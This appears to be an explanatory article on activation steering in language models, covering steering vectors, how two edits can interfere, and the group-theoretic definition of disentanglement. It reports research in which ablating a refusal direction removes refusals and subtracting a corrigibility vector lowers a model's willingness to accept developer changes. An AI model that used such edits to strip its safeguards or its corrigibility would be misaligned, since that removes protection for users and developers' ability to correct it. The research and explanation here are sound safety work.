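# When two safety-relevant concepts in a language model can be steered independently

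## Steering vectors and three meanings of independence

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes between prompt and answer, without changing its weights. One such edit can make a model less inclined to flatter its users, and another can make it less inclined to invent facts. A developer who wants both has to know whether two edits that work separately will also work together. One possible definition of this independence comes from group theory, the mathematics of transformations that can be chained and undone. But two edits can interfere with each other in at least three ways, and a pair that passes a check for one may fail the checks for the others.

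### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token of a text, appends it, and repeats. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might become 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model looks this number up in a table to get a vector, which in current models is usually a list of more than a thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

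The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is an activation. Each layer changes it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each token's vector on its own. Writing $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at layer $\ell$, *Selective Steering* (2026) sets out the update like this:

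$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

(Norm rescales the vector before each step.) The plus signs mean that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, so the activation at any depth is the token's original vector plus the contributions of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Anything added to the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an edit at one layer can still affect the output many layers later.

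### Computing a steering vector

Steering relies on an empirical regularity: many traits that people can name correspond, roughly, to directions in the space of activations. The usual way to find such a direction is to compare two sets of examples. The researcher collects texts $D^+$ that show the behaviour and texts $D^-$ that show its opposite, runs the model on all of them, records the activations at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

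$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

The result $v$ is a difference-of-means steering vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. They ran each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, and recorded the activation at the letter. The two prompts in a pair differ by a single token, so subtracting their activations removes most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. An earlier version used a single pair of prompts; averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the noise. More elaborate methods exist, but *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still adopts this one as the simple and well-supported choice.

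One of their demonstrations prompted Llama 2 7B with the claim that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when twice the sycophancy vector was added at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet when the same amount was subtracted.

### Adding a direction and removing one

There are two basic ways to use a steering vector. Activation addition shifts the activation along it by a chosen amount:

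$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the behaviour down. Directional ablation instead removes whatever component the activation has along the direction, where $\hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$ is the vector scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Addition preserves the difference between two activations, while ablation can erase it. For example, let $v = \hat v = (1, 0)$, and take the activations $(3, 4)$ and $(-1, 4)$, which differ only along $v$. Addition with $\alpha = 2$ gives $(5, 4)$ and $(1, 4)$, which are as far apart as before. Ablation gives $(0, 4)$ for both, so a later layer receives the same input in either case.

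Standard ablation has no strength setting. Researchers commonly apply it at every token and every layer, as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes, whereas they often apply addition at only one layer. Ablation can have a large effect. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), removing one refusal direction at every position of the prompt moved the mean log-odds of refusing from 4.943 to −4.064, or from about 140 to 1 in favour of refusing to about 58 to 1 against.

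An edit's downstream effects are harder to predict than the edit itself. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the result of adding a steering vector into the vector $\alpha v$, which the residual stream carries through to the output, and a remainder for every other effect on the logits. If a developer adds two vectors at the same layer, the activation there is exactly $h + \alpha v + \beta w$. The remainders need not add up in the same way, because attention and MLP steps are not linear, so the two vectors can still combine badly in the model's behaviour.

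### Which behaviours, and how well they steer

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, gives working definitions of four safety-relevant concepts that recur in this literature. Sycophancy is uncritical agreement with the user. Refusal is declining to answer, which the benchmark measures on harmful requests. Hallucination covers both answers that contradict the supplied context and claims supported by neither the context nor the training data. Bias covers demographic stereotyping and agreement with toxic statements about a group.

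A developer may want to adjust two behaviours at once because a false claim and pressure to accept it can arrive in the same message. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) describe a user who insists on a value of 6.2 mmol/L where the patient's record has 4.2; the unsteered model agrees and says to give calcium gluconate. They add one vector against hallucination and another against sycophancy, each with its own strength. A developer may also need a second control to protect something that the first one damages. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests joint steering because a model trained or steered to resist pressure may also stop revising its answers when the user has a good argument. Fine-tuning is a poor substitute where the combinations vary. Radevski, Gashteovski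 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* that $N$ behaviours that users can switch on and off freely would need $2^N$ separate training runs.

Steering vectors barely change some behaviours, though. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 datasets. They varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how strongly the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour, and defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting line. On many datasets the typical slope was close to zero, and on several of them the vector shifted the model's preference in the wrong direction for almost half the inputs. The pattern was similar in two quite different models, which suggests that steerability depends more on the behaviour (or the dataset used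 to represent it) than on the model.

Panickssery and colleagues' results for Llama 2 13B show the same unevenness. Adding the vector for corrigibility, a willingness to accept changes from developers, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. For sycophancy, the average probability without steering was 0.63. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.56, but adding the vector, which should have raised it, also lowered it slightly, to 0.60.

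Results also depend on whether steering is meant to suppress a behaviour or increase it. Siu and colleagues found refusal the easiest behaviour to suppress, while their attempts to reduce hallucination had much weaker results. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found hallucination among the most steerable of 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were trying to increase it. They also found that the target trait grew with steering strength up to a moderate level and then declined, while the coherence of the text fell throughout. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, saw almost no effect on toxicity below a strength of about 2, by which point text quality was already suffering. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports no direction that could be used to control how readily two small models give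 in to pushback.

A steering vector that has no effect will pass most tests of non-interference. Before testing whether two vectors interfere with each other, one therefore has to check that each changes the behaviour it targets.

### Cross-effect, interaction and order effect

Suppose a developer has two working vectors, A targeting sycophancy and B targeting hallucination, and scores sycophancy as the percentage of a fixed set of prompts that get a sycophantic answer. In this invented example, the score is 40% without steering. Vector A alone lowers it to 20%, as intended. Vector B alone raises it to 50%, and with both vectors it is 45%.

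The rise from 40% to 50% is a cross-effect of +10 points, meaning that steering one concept changed the score of another. Some papers, including Siu and colleagues', call this entanglement. A cross-effect in one direction doesn't imply one in the other, so each direction has to be measured separately. When Braun and colleagues steered a Qwen model towards toxicity, its summaries also became more negative in sentiment, but steering sentiment left toxicity roughly unchanged.

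Now take the 45%. A lowers sycophancy by 20 points and B raises it by 10, so if the two effects simply added up, the pair would give 40 − 20 + 10 = 30%. The observed score is 15 points higher. This gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is the interaction. With $y_0$ for the unsteered score and $y_A$, $y_B$ and $y_{AB}$ for the steered ones,

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0 = 45 - 20 - 50 + 40 = 15.$$

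Statisticians use the word in the same sense. The textbook by Navarro and Foxcroft shows in symbols that, without an interaction, the separate effects add up exactly to the group means. One can also read the 15 points as a loss of control. On its own, A reduces sycophancy by 20 points, but when B is active it reduces it by only 5, from 50% to 45%. A developer who knew about the cross-effect and had corrected for it would still expect 30%, an improvement on the unsteered model, but would ship a model that is more sycophantic than the unsteered one.

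Interactions can also be close to zero. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, two directions closed 54.5% and 21.0% of the gap between the positive and negative conditions when applied separately, and 74.9% when applied together. The separate figures sum to 75.5%, so the interaction was −0.6 percentage points.

An order effect is a difference in outcome that depends on which edit comes first. Two additions at the same layer cannot have one, because $h + \alpha v + \beta w$ is the same vector whichever term is added first, but two ablations can. Suppose the activation is $(3, 1)$ and the two directions are $(1, 0)$ and the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Removing the component along the first direction gives $(0, 1)$, and then removing the component along the diagonal gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$. In the opposite order, the activation becomes $(1, -1)$ and then $(0, -1)$. In the first sequence, the second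 ablation also partly undoes the first, because it changes the component along $(1, 0)$ from zero to −0.5. If the two directions were at right angles, the order would make no difference. The group-theoretic definition of disentanglement excludes order effects because it requires transformations that belong to different factors to commute.

Radevski and colleagues measure an order effect directly, but for a different kind of steering. They train special input tokens that each stand for an instruction, such as answering in French, and compare how often the model satisfies all the instructions for each order of the tokens. Their "order variance" is the largest difference in accuracy between any two orders.

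Each failure can occur without the other two. The table repeats the example above, then gives one invented case of each failure occurring alone. Sycophancy is the score in every case.

| Case | Unsteered | A only | B only | A then B | B then A | Cross-effect of B | Interaction | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 40% | 20% | 50% | 45% | 45% | +10 | +15 | 0 |
| Cross-effect alone | 40% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% | +10 | 0 | 0 |
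| Interaction alone | 40% | 20% | 40% | 35% | 35% | 0 | +15 | 0 |
| Order effect alone | 40% | 20% | 40% | 15% | 25% | 0 | 0 on average | 10 |

The third case is dangerous because an audit that tests vectors one at a time would miss it. Vector B does not change sycophancy when the developer tests it alone, but it cancels three quarters of A's effect when the two are applied together.

The interaction in the last case is zero only because it is computed from the average of the two orders' scores, 15% and 25%, which equals the additive prediction of 20%. When the two orders give different scores, at most one can equal the additive prediction, so an order effect always comes with an interaction in at least one order. Averaging the scores and reporting their spread separately is a reasonable way to distinguish interaction from order effects, and Radevski and colleagues report accuracy this way.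 But a developer who will apply the edits in only one order should compute the interaction for that order.

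## The definition of disentanglement by symmetry

The group-theoretic definition comes from research on images. Researchers wanted a network's internal code for a picture to keep aspects of the scene separate, for example by storing a ball's position in some numbers and its colour in others. They called such a code disentangled but disagreed about what the word required. Some wanted exactly one number per aspect, others allowed several, and they also disagreed about what counted as an aspect. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) proposed defining an aspect by changes to the scene, as something that one set of transformations alters and the others leave alone. They took the idea from physicists, who have learned a great deal by studying symmetries, which are transformations that preserve some property of a system. The paper leaves open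 how to train a network that meets the definition.

### Groups, direct products and actions

Picture a counter on a ring of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It can stay put or move one, two or three steps to the right, and a step right from cell 3 leads back to cell 0. Any two of these moves in succession have the same result as one of the four, staying put changes nothing, and every move has another that undoes it (three steps right undo one step right). That makes the moves a group. In general, a group is a set $G$ with an operation $\circ$ that combines any two elements into another element of $G$ and meets three requirements:

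- The bracketing makes no difference: $(g \circ h) \circ k = g \circ (h \circ k)$.
- There is an identity element $e$ with $e \circ g = g \circ e = g$ for every $g$.
- Every $g$ has an inverse $g^{-1}$ with $g \circ g^{-1} = g^{-1} \circ g = e$.

The moves on a ring of $N$ cells form the cyclic group $C_N$. Its elements commute, since taking two steps and then one leads to the same cell as taking one and then two. The definition of a group does not require elements to commute.

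The direct product $G_1 \times G_2$ consists of all pairs $(g_1, g_2)$, which combine component by component. If the counter also has one of four colours, arranged in a ring of their own, then the moves and colour changes together form $C_4 \times C_4$. One of its 16 elements is "one step right and two colours on". Elements from different factors always commute, even if elements within a factor do not:

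$$(g_1, e) \circ (e, g_2) = (g_1, g_2) = (e, g_2) \circ (g_1, e)$$

A group action specifies what each element of a group does to the points of a space $X$. The identity must leave every point fixed, so $e \cdot x = x$, and applying $h$ and then $g$ must have the same effect as applying $g \circ h$, so $g \cdot (h \cdot x) = (g \circ h) \cdot x$. One group can act on several spaces. $C_4$ acts on the ring by moving the counter, and it also acts on the plane if each step right corresponds to a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin.

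Equivariance links two such actions. Let $f$ place the four cells on a circle, with cell 0 at $(1,0)$, cell 1 at $(0,1)$, cell 2 at $(-1,0)$ and cell 3 at $(0,-1)$. Starting from cell 1, one can step right to cell 2 and then encode it, which gives $(-1,0)$. Or one can encode cell 1 as $(0,1)$ and then make a quarter turn, which also gives $(-1,0)$. The two routes agree for every cell and every move, including the step from cell 3 back to cell 0, so $f$ is equivariant:

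$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w)$$

### The three conditions

Let $W$ be the set of possible states of the world. Some process $b$, such as a camera or a graphics engine, turns a state into an observation, and an encoder $h$ turns the observation into a point in a space $Z$, the representation. Write $f$ for the two steps together, so that $f(w) = h(b(w))$. Suppose also that a group $G$ acts on $W$ and is a direct product $G_1 \times \dots \times G_n$. Higgins and colleagues call the representation disentangled with respect to this decomposition if it meets three conditions:

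1. $G$ also acts on $Z$.
2. The map $f$ is equivariant.
3. $Z$ splits into parts $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ such that only $G_i$ affects $Z_i$ and all the other factors leave it fixed.

With two factors, the third condition means that

$$(g_1, g_2) \cdot (z_1, z_2) = (g_1 \cdot z_1,\; g_2 \cdot z_2).$$

Each part can have any number of dimensions, which resolves the old dispute over whether each aspect should be represented by a single number. The parts don't have to line up with the coordinate axes of $Z$. They also don't have to be at right angles to each other, as *Disentangled Representation Learning through Unsupervised Symmetry Group Discovery* (Dang-Nhu, Annabi and Argentieri, 2026) points out.

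Read literally, the three conditions allow a useless encoder. If $h$ sends every image to the same point and $G$ acts on $Z$ by doing nothing, then $f$ is equivariant, and no part of $Z$ responds to the wrong factor because no part responds at all. A steering vector with no effect passes tests of non-interference for the same reason. Dang-Nhu and colleagues rule out such encoders with a fourth condition, that $h$ must give different observations different codes. They also prove that the definition can be satisfied only if observations reveal everything about the state that affects how it responds to actions. If a ball can hide in either of two places behind a wall and the images look the same, no encoder can satisfy the definition. Higgins and colleagues expect that in practice an agent can avoid this problem by moving to a better viewpoint.

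### Position and colour in a grid world

Their running example is an object on an $N \times N$ grid. It can move horizontally or vertically and change colour along a ring of $N$ hues, and if it leaves the grid on one side, it reappears on the opposite side. This world has $N^3$ states, and its group is $G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, with one copy of $C_N$ each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. In a disentangled representation, recolouring the object leaves both position parts unchanged.

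Higgins and colleagues trained an existing model, a variational autoencoder (VAE), on images of such a world. A VAE compresses each image to a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the image from them. The model learned a code of roughly the form $(\lambda_x x, \lambda_y y, \lambda_c c)$, with one coordinate proportional to each property. Each kind of change moved only its own coordinate, as the third condition requires. But the model represented the rings as lines. A step right adds the constant $\lambda_x$ to the first coordinate everywhere except at the edge of the grid, where the coordinate jumps back.

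A code that keeps the rings is easy to write down by hand. Let $\omega = e^{2\pi i/N}$, so that multiplying by $\omega$ makes $1/N$ of a full turn, and set

$$f(x, y, c) = \left(\omega^x,\; \omega^y,\; \omega^c\right).$$

Each of these complex numbers is a point on a circle, so the code applies the earlier map from ring to circle three times and uses six real numbers in all. A step right moves the first point $1/N$ of the way around its circle and does not change the other two. After $N$ steps right, the code returns to its starting value.

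### Rotations in three dimensions

The rotations of an object cannot be split by axis in the same way, because the result of turning it about two axes depends on the order of the turns. For example, a quarter turn about the $x$-axis moves the point $(0,0,1)$ on the object to $(0,-1,0)$, and a quarter turn about the $y$-axis then leaves it there, because it now lies on that axis. In the opposite order, the turn about the $y$-axis moves the point to $(1,0,0)$, and the turn about the $x$-axis leaves it there.

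The rotations about any one axis form a subgroup, meaning a group inside the larger group, and the subgroups for the three axes together generate every rotation in three dimensions. But elements of different factors in a direct product must commute, and rotations about different axes generally don't, so the full rotation group, $SO(3)$, is not the direct product of these subgroups. The definition therefore rules out a representation with a separate part for each axis, and the three axes have to share one. Rotation as a whole can still be separate from colour, because turning an object and repainting it commute.

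Qiu (2022), in *Commutativity and Disentanglement from the Manifold Perspective*, describes what goes wrong when one tries to separate operations that do not commute. The example is a set of portraits in which the face has been shifted across the picture and rotated about the picture's centre. A function can generate all of them by shifting the face and then rotating it, with a control for each operation. But when the rotation control is set to 45 degrees, the horizontal shift control moves the face diagonally. If the function rotates first, the shift controls work as intended, but the rotation control turns the face about its own centre instead of the picture's. Both orders can produce every image, but in each, at least one control does not match its label.

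Qiu also proves that several groups acting on the same data combine into an action of their direct product if and only if their actions commute. This combined action need not split into separate parts. For example, if two groups both move the same counter around its ring, their actions commute, but no code that tells the cells apart can give each group its own part. Qiu's version of the theorem for continuous changes excludes such cases by requiring the changes to be linearly independent at every point, which means that none is a linear combination of the others.

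### The linear version

*Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) notes that there is no flat vector space in which vector addition corresponds to performing three-dimensional rotations in succession. The order of these rotations can affect the result, while a sum of vectors is the same in any order. The linear version of the definition avoids this problem by using matrices, whose product can depend on their order.

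In this version, each group element $g$ acts on $Z$ as an invertible matrix $\rho(g)$, and the matrices multiply as the elements combine, so $\rho(g \circ h) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$. Mathematicians call $\rho$ a representation of the group, which is a different sense of the word from the representation of an image. In coordinates that match the parts of $Z$, linear disentanglement means that every matrix is block-diagonal. In the grid world, moving the object $a$ cells across and $b$ cells up and changing its colour by $d$ steps corresponds to

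$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix} R(2\pi a/N) & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & R(2\pi b/N) & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & R(2\pi d/N) \end{pmatrix}$$

where $R(\theta)$ is the $2 \times 2$ matrix that rotates a plane by the angle $\theta$. The zeros off the diagonal keep each kind of change out of the other parts.

The code that the VAE learned is not a linear disentangled representation, because it changes by adding a constant, which moves the origin, and no matrix multiplication can do that. Activation addition is also a shift of this kind. Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, found that standard VAEs do not generally have linear disentangled representations and need a different training objective to learn them.

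A matrix can look tangled merely because of the choice of coordinates, but irreducible representations provide a test that does not depend on coordinates. A subspace of $Z$ is invariant if no group element moves a point out of it, and a representation is irreducible if its only invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. Under certain conditions (a finite group is enough), $Z$ splits completely into irreducible pieces, and every such splitting gives the same kinds of piece. When the group is $G_1 \times G_2$, each piece combines an irreducible representation of $G_1$ with one of $G_2$. The representation is linearly disentangled if, in every piece, at most one of the two groups has any effect.

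To see the test at work, ignore vertical position, so that the group is $G_x \times G_c$. Each irreducible piece is then a single complex number. Moving the object $a$ cells and changing its colour by $d$ steps multiplies that number by

$$e^{2\pi i (ka + ld)/N}$$

for some fixed whole numbers $k$ and $l$ between 0 and $N-1$. The piece responds to position if $k$ is not zero and to colour if $l$ is not zero. The code $(e^{2\pi i x/N}, e^{2\pi i c/N})$ has one piece with $(k,l) = (1,0)$ and one with $(0,1)$, so it passes. Now compare it with

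$$\left(e^{2\pi i x/N},\; e^{2\pi i (x+c)/N}\right).$$

This code contains the same information, since subtracting the first angle from the second gives the colour. But its second piece has $(k,l) = (1,1)$, so it responds to both kinds of change, and no linear change of coordinates will separate them. A code can therefore let us recover both properties without being disentangled.

The same reasoning extends from finite groups to continuous ones, such as rotations. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (2025) bases it on the isotypic decomposition, a theorem that covers both and collects all pieces of the same kind into one subspace.

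### One group, several decompositions

A representation is disentangled only with respect to a particular decomposition of the group, and Higgins and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied a useful one. This is the most important assumption for anyone who wants to use the definition as a test.

Some of the freedom in choosing how to split the group is harmless. One can split the grid world's group into $G_x \times G_y \times G_c$, or into $G_p \times G_c$, where the position group $G_p$ combines horizontal and vertical movement. A code that mixes horizontal with vertical position but keeps both separate from colour is entangled under the three-way split and disentangled under the two-way one. Which split is better depends on the task.

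Other decompositions mix position with colour. Let $H_1$ contain the changes that move the object $a$ cells right and turn its colour $a$ steps back, for every $a$, and let $H_2$ contain the pure colour changes. Any combination of a move and a colour change is the product of exactly one element of $H_1$ and one element of $H_2$, and the two kinds of element commute, so $H_1 \times H_2$ is as valid a decomposition as $G_x \times G_c$. Under this decomposition, the code that failed above passes, because an element of $H_1$ changes $x$ but not $x + c$ and so turns only the code's first number, while a pure colour change turns only the second. The code that keeps position and colour apart now fails, because $H_1$ turns both of its numbers.

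Both decompositions consist of two copies of $C_N$, and the abstract group gives no reason to prefer either. Higgins and colleagues regard the mixed kind as "possible, but not natural". They believe that the structure of the world determines which is natural and that an agent could discover it by acting and observing what stays the same, but they leave the method to future work. To apply the definition to safety concepts, someone would likewise first have to specify what it means to change sycophancy and nothing else. A test based on the definition would not correct a bad specification.

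Acting in the world does not always settle the matter. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare a grid of two cells by three, where the agent can take one step along either side, with a ring of six cells, where the agent's two actions are a jump of two cells and a jump of three. Both worlds wrap around at the edges. On the ring, repeated jumps of three visit two cells and repeated jumps of two visit three, and the two jumps together reach all six cells, just as the two steps do on the grid. From the agent's side the worlds are indistinguishable, although one has two spatial dimensions and the other has one. In group terms, $C_6$ and $C_2 \times C_3$ are the same group. (Higgins and colleagues suggest that a ring of four cells may also split into smaller factors, but that is a slip. In $C_2 \times C_2$ every element undoes itself, whereas a single step on a ring of four takes four repetitions to get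 back.)

### Learning the group from sequences of actions

In *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020) trained networks to find the structure of simulated worlds without specifying the symmetry group in advance. They used sequences in which each action leads from one observation to the next, because *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) had shown that static observations are not enough.

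Their method assigns each action a rotation matrix in $n$ dimensions, built from one rotation for every pair of coordinates. Each of these rotations has one adjustable angle, so four dimensions give six angles per action. An encoder turns an image into a vector of length one, which is multiplied by the matrices for the next few actions in turn. A decoder then converts the result into a predicted image. Training adjusts the angles, the encoder and the decoder together until the predictions match the images that followed.

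This encourages equivariance but doesn't separate anything, so Quessard and colleagues add a penalty on entanglement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = \sum_a \; \sum_{(i,j) \neq (\alpha,\beta)} \left|\theta^a_{i,j}\right|^2$$

Here $\theta^a_{i,j}$ is the angle by which action $a$ rotates the plane of coordinates $i$ and $j$, and $(\alpha,\beta)$ is the plane that action rotates by the largest angle. The penalty is zero when each action rotates only one plane.

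On a $10 \times 10$ grid with wrap-around edges, the network learned to represent vertical moves as rotations of one plane by 36 degrees, a tenth of a full turn, and horizontal moves as rotations of another. Without the penalty, it learned the same group but spread the actions over more planes, with an entanglement of 0.32 instead of 0.00012. In another world, six actions turned a teapot by 72 degrees about one of three axes, and two cycled through five background colours. The network used three of its five dimensions for the rotations and two for colour, as the theory predicts.

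However, the penalty favours simple matrices for the agent's particular actions, so minimising it may not produce the natural decomposition. Suppose an agent can only change the object's colour or perform a combined action that moves the object one cell right and turns its colour one step back. A code that separates position from colour needs two rotations for the combined action, so it incurs a penalty. The mixed code, with $x$ in one plane and $x + c$ in the other, needs only one rotation per action and incurs none. Quessard and colleagues avoided this problem by using actions that each changed only one property.

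Dang-Nhu and colleagues explicitly assume that every available action belongs to exactly one factor of the group, and report experiments in which related methods depend on a similar assumption. They also assume that any two actions in the same factor differ only by some available action repeated a limited number of times. Given these assumptions, a finite and fully observable world, and data covering every possible transition, they prove that an algorithm can recover the decomposition after enough training. This is progress on the problem that Higgins and colleagues set aside, but the result depends partly on these assumptions. On the ring of six, the two jumps differ by one cell, and repeating either jump never moves the agent by exactly one cell in either direction. The algorithm therefore puts the jumps in different factors and treats the world as a grid, even if it is really a ring. *Homomorphism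 Autoencoder* (2022) also starts from an agent that observes transitions without necessarily knowing how to decompose them, and it pushes training towards block-diagonal matrices.

### Turning the definition into a score

Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*, devised a way to measure how close an encoder comes to the linear definition. They undo each transformation in the code and check whether the results coincide. Suppose that every image $x_n$ comes from applying a known transformation $g_n$ to one base image $x_0$. If the encoder $h$ is equivariant, then applying the inverse matrix $\rho(g_n)^{-1}$ to the code $h(x_n)$ gives the code of the base image, whichever $n$ one starts from. The score is the average squared distance of the results from their mean $M$:

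$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert \rho(g_n)^{-1} h(x_n) - M \right\rVert^2, \qquad M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho(g_n)^{-1} h(x_n)$$

A score of zero is perfect, and higher scores are worse. For example, suppose an encoder places cells 0, 1 and 3 of the four-cell ring correctly on the circle but puts cell 2 at $(0,1)$, on top of cell 1. Undoing the quarter turns puts cell 2's code at $(0,-1)$ and the other three at $(1,0)$. Their mean is $(0.75, -0.25)$, and the score is 0.375.

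This simple form requires the right matrices in advance. The full metric looks for the best ones:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{LSBD}} = \inf_{\rho \in \mathcal{P}(G,Z)} \int_G \left\lVert \rho(g)^{-1} h(g \cdot x_0) - M_\rho \right\rVert_\rho^2 \, d\nu(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(G,Z)$ is the set of all linearly disentangled representations of $G$ on $Z$, $\nu$ is the distribution of transformations in the data, and $M_\rho$ is again the mean. The norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\rho$ puts the different parts of the code on the same scale. In practice, Tonnaer and colleagues compute an upper bound for groups whose factors are all rotations of a plane. For each factor, they isolate the variation it causes in the code, project it onto the two directions of greatest variation, and test which whole-number rotation speed fits best. They then average the results over the factors.

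Computing the score requires the group, its decomposition and, for every image, the transformation that produced it. The researchers had all of this because they used image sets with simple symmetries. Square shows a white square shifted in two directions, and Arrow and Airplane show an object that rotates and changes colour. Each of these three sets has two factors with 64 settings each, giving 4,096 images. ModelNet40 (rendered aircraft) and COIL-100 (photographs of objects on a turntable) contain many objects, with rotation as the only symmetry.

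The table gives average scores over ten training runs. The second column shows the best of eight VAE-based methods that were not designed for this definition. The last column shows Tonnaer and colleagues' model, LSBD-VAE, trained with transformation labels for all images.

| Image set | Best of eight standard methods | Method of Quessard and colleagues | LSBD-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.634 | 1.686 | 0.000 |
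| Arrow | 1.013 | 1.183 | 0.000 |
| Airplane | 0.994 | 0.558 | 0.132 |
| ModelNet40 | 0.281 | 0.134 | 0.041 |
| COIL-100 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.112 |

LSBD-VAE had a large advantage, since its designers gave it the group and trained it to minimise a version of the score. The small number of labels it needed is more informative. On Square, labelling the transformation between the two images in each of 512 pairs, a quarter of the data, brought the score to 0.000. Arrow took 768 pairs, and with 256 the score was still 1.475. The results for Quessard and colleagues' method are harder to interpret, because Tonnaer and colleagues could only partly reproduce its published performance. On Arrow, the method learned the rotations but not the colours.

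Older measures of disentanglement can differ sharply from the symmetry-based score, where lower is better. On Arrow, a plain VAE got a perfect 1.000 on one older measure but a poor symmetry-based score of 1.316. LSBD-VAE had a symmetry-based score of 0.000 but got only 0.027 out of 1 on another older measure. That measure is designed for representations that encode each factor in a single number, and a factor that runs in a ring needs at least two.

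A poor score can reflect the choice of decomposition as well as the encoder. The code that stores $x$ and $x + c$ would score above zero when measured against position and colour, but exactly zero when measured against $H_1$ and $H_2$.

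## What the symmetry definition says about steering

To test a pair of steering vectors against the symmetry definition, one needs a group, a way to split it into factors and a rule for how its elements change activations. For activation addition, all three are easy to write down. Let $u$ and $v$ be the steering vectors for two concepts. The pairs of strengths $(\alpha, \beta)$ form a group under addition, with one factor for each vector, and each pair acts on an activation by

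$$(\alpha, \beta) \cdot h = h + \alpha u + \beta v.$$

The obvious test is whether this action splits at the layer where the developer makes the edit. Almost every pair of vectors passes it.

### Additions at one layer

Two additions at one layer have no order effect, so it remains only to split the space of activations into parts that each respond to one of the vectors. If $u$ and $v$ are not parallel, there is exactly one way to write an activation as

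$$h = a u + b v + r,$$

where $r$ is at right angles to both vectors. Adding $\alpha u$ raises $a$ by $\alpha$ and leaves $b$ and $r$ alone, and adding $\beta v$ changes only $b$. So $a$ and $b$ are the separate parts that the definition requires. (The remainder $r$ can join either part, since neither vector changes it.)

The angle between the vectors makes no difference. For example, $u = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.99, 0.141)$ have a cosine of 0.99 and are about 8 degrees apart. Written as $au + bv$, the activation $(1, 1)$ has $a \approx -6.0$ and $b \approx 7.1$. Adding $v$ raises $b$ to 8.1 and leaves $a$ unchanged. The definition allows any coordinates, including awkward ones like these.

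Only parallel vectors fail the test, because they change the same coordinate. Vectors computed from different sets of examples are almost never exactly parallel. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared the steering vectors for five conversational tones in a small Llama model. They found a cosine of −0.45 between concise and expert and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. They warn that the first pair can partly cancel when added and the second can overshoot, yet both pairs pass the test easily.

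Two random vectors with no useful effect would also pass the test. So far it covers the first and third of Higgins and colleagues' conditions, that the group acts on the representation and that the action splits. The second condition, equivariance, ties the action to changes in the world, and nothing yet connects adding $u$ to a change in sycophancy.

### Ablations, alone and with additions

Directional ablation gives the test more to do. For a unit vector $u$, ablation multiplies the activation by the matrix $P_u = I - uu^\top$, where $uu^\top$ turns $h$ into its component along $u$. Multiplying out the two orders gives

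$$P_u P_v = I - uu^\top - vv^\top + (u \cdot v)\,uv^\top, \qquad P_v P_u = I - uu^\top - vv^\top + (u \cdot v)\,vu^\top.$$

The matrix on the right acts first, so $P_u P_v$ ablates $v$ and then $u$. The difference between the two orders is

$$P_u P_v - P_v P_u = (u \cdot v)\left(uv^\top - vu^\top\right).$$

This is zero only if $u$ and $v$ are at right angles, which makes the first factor zero, or parallel, which makes the second zero.

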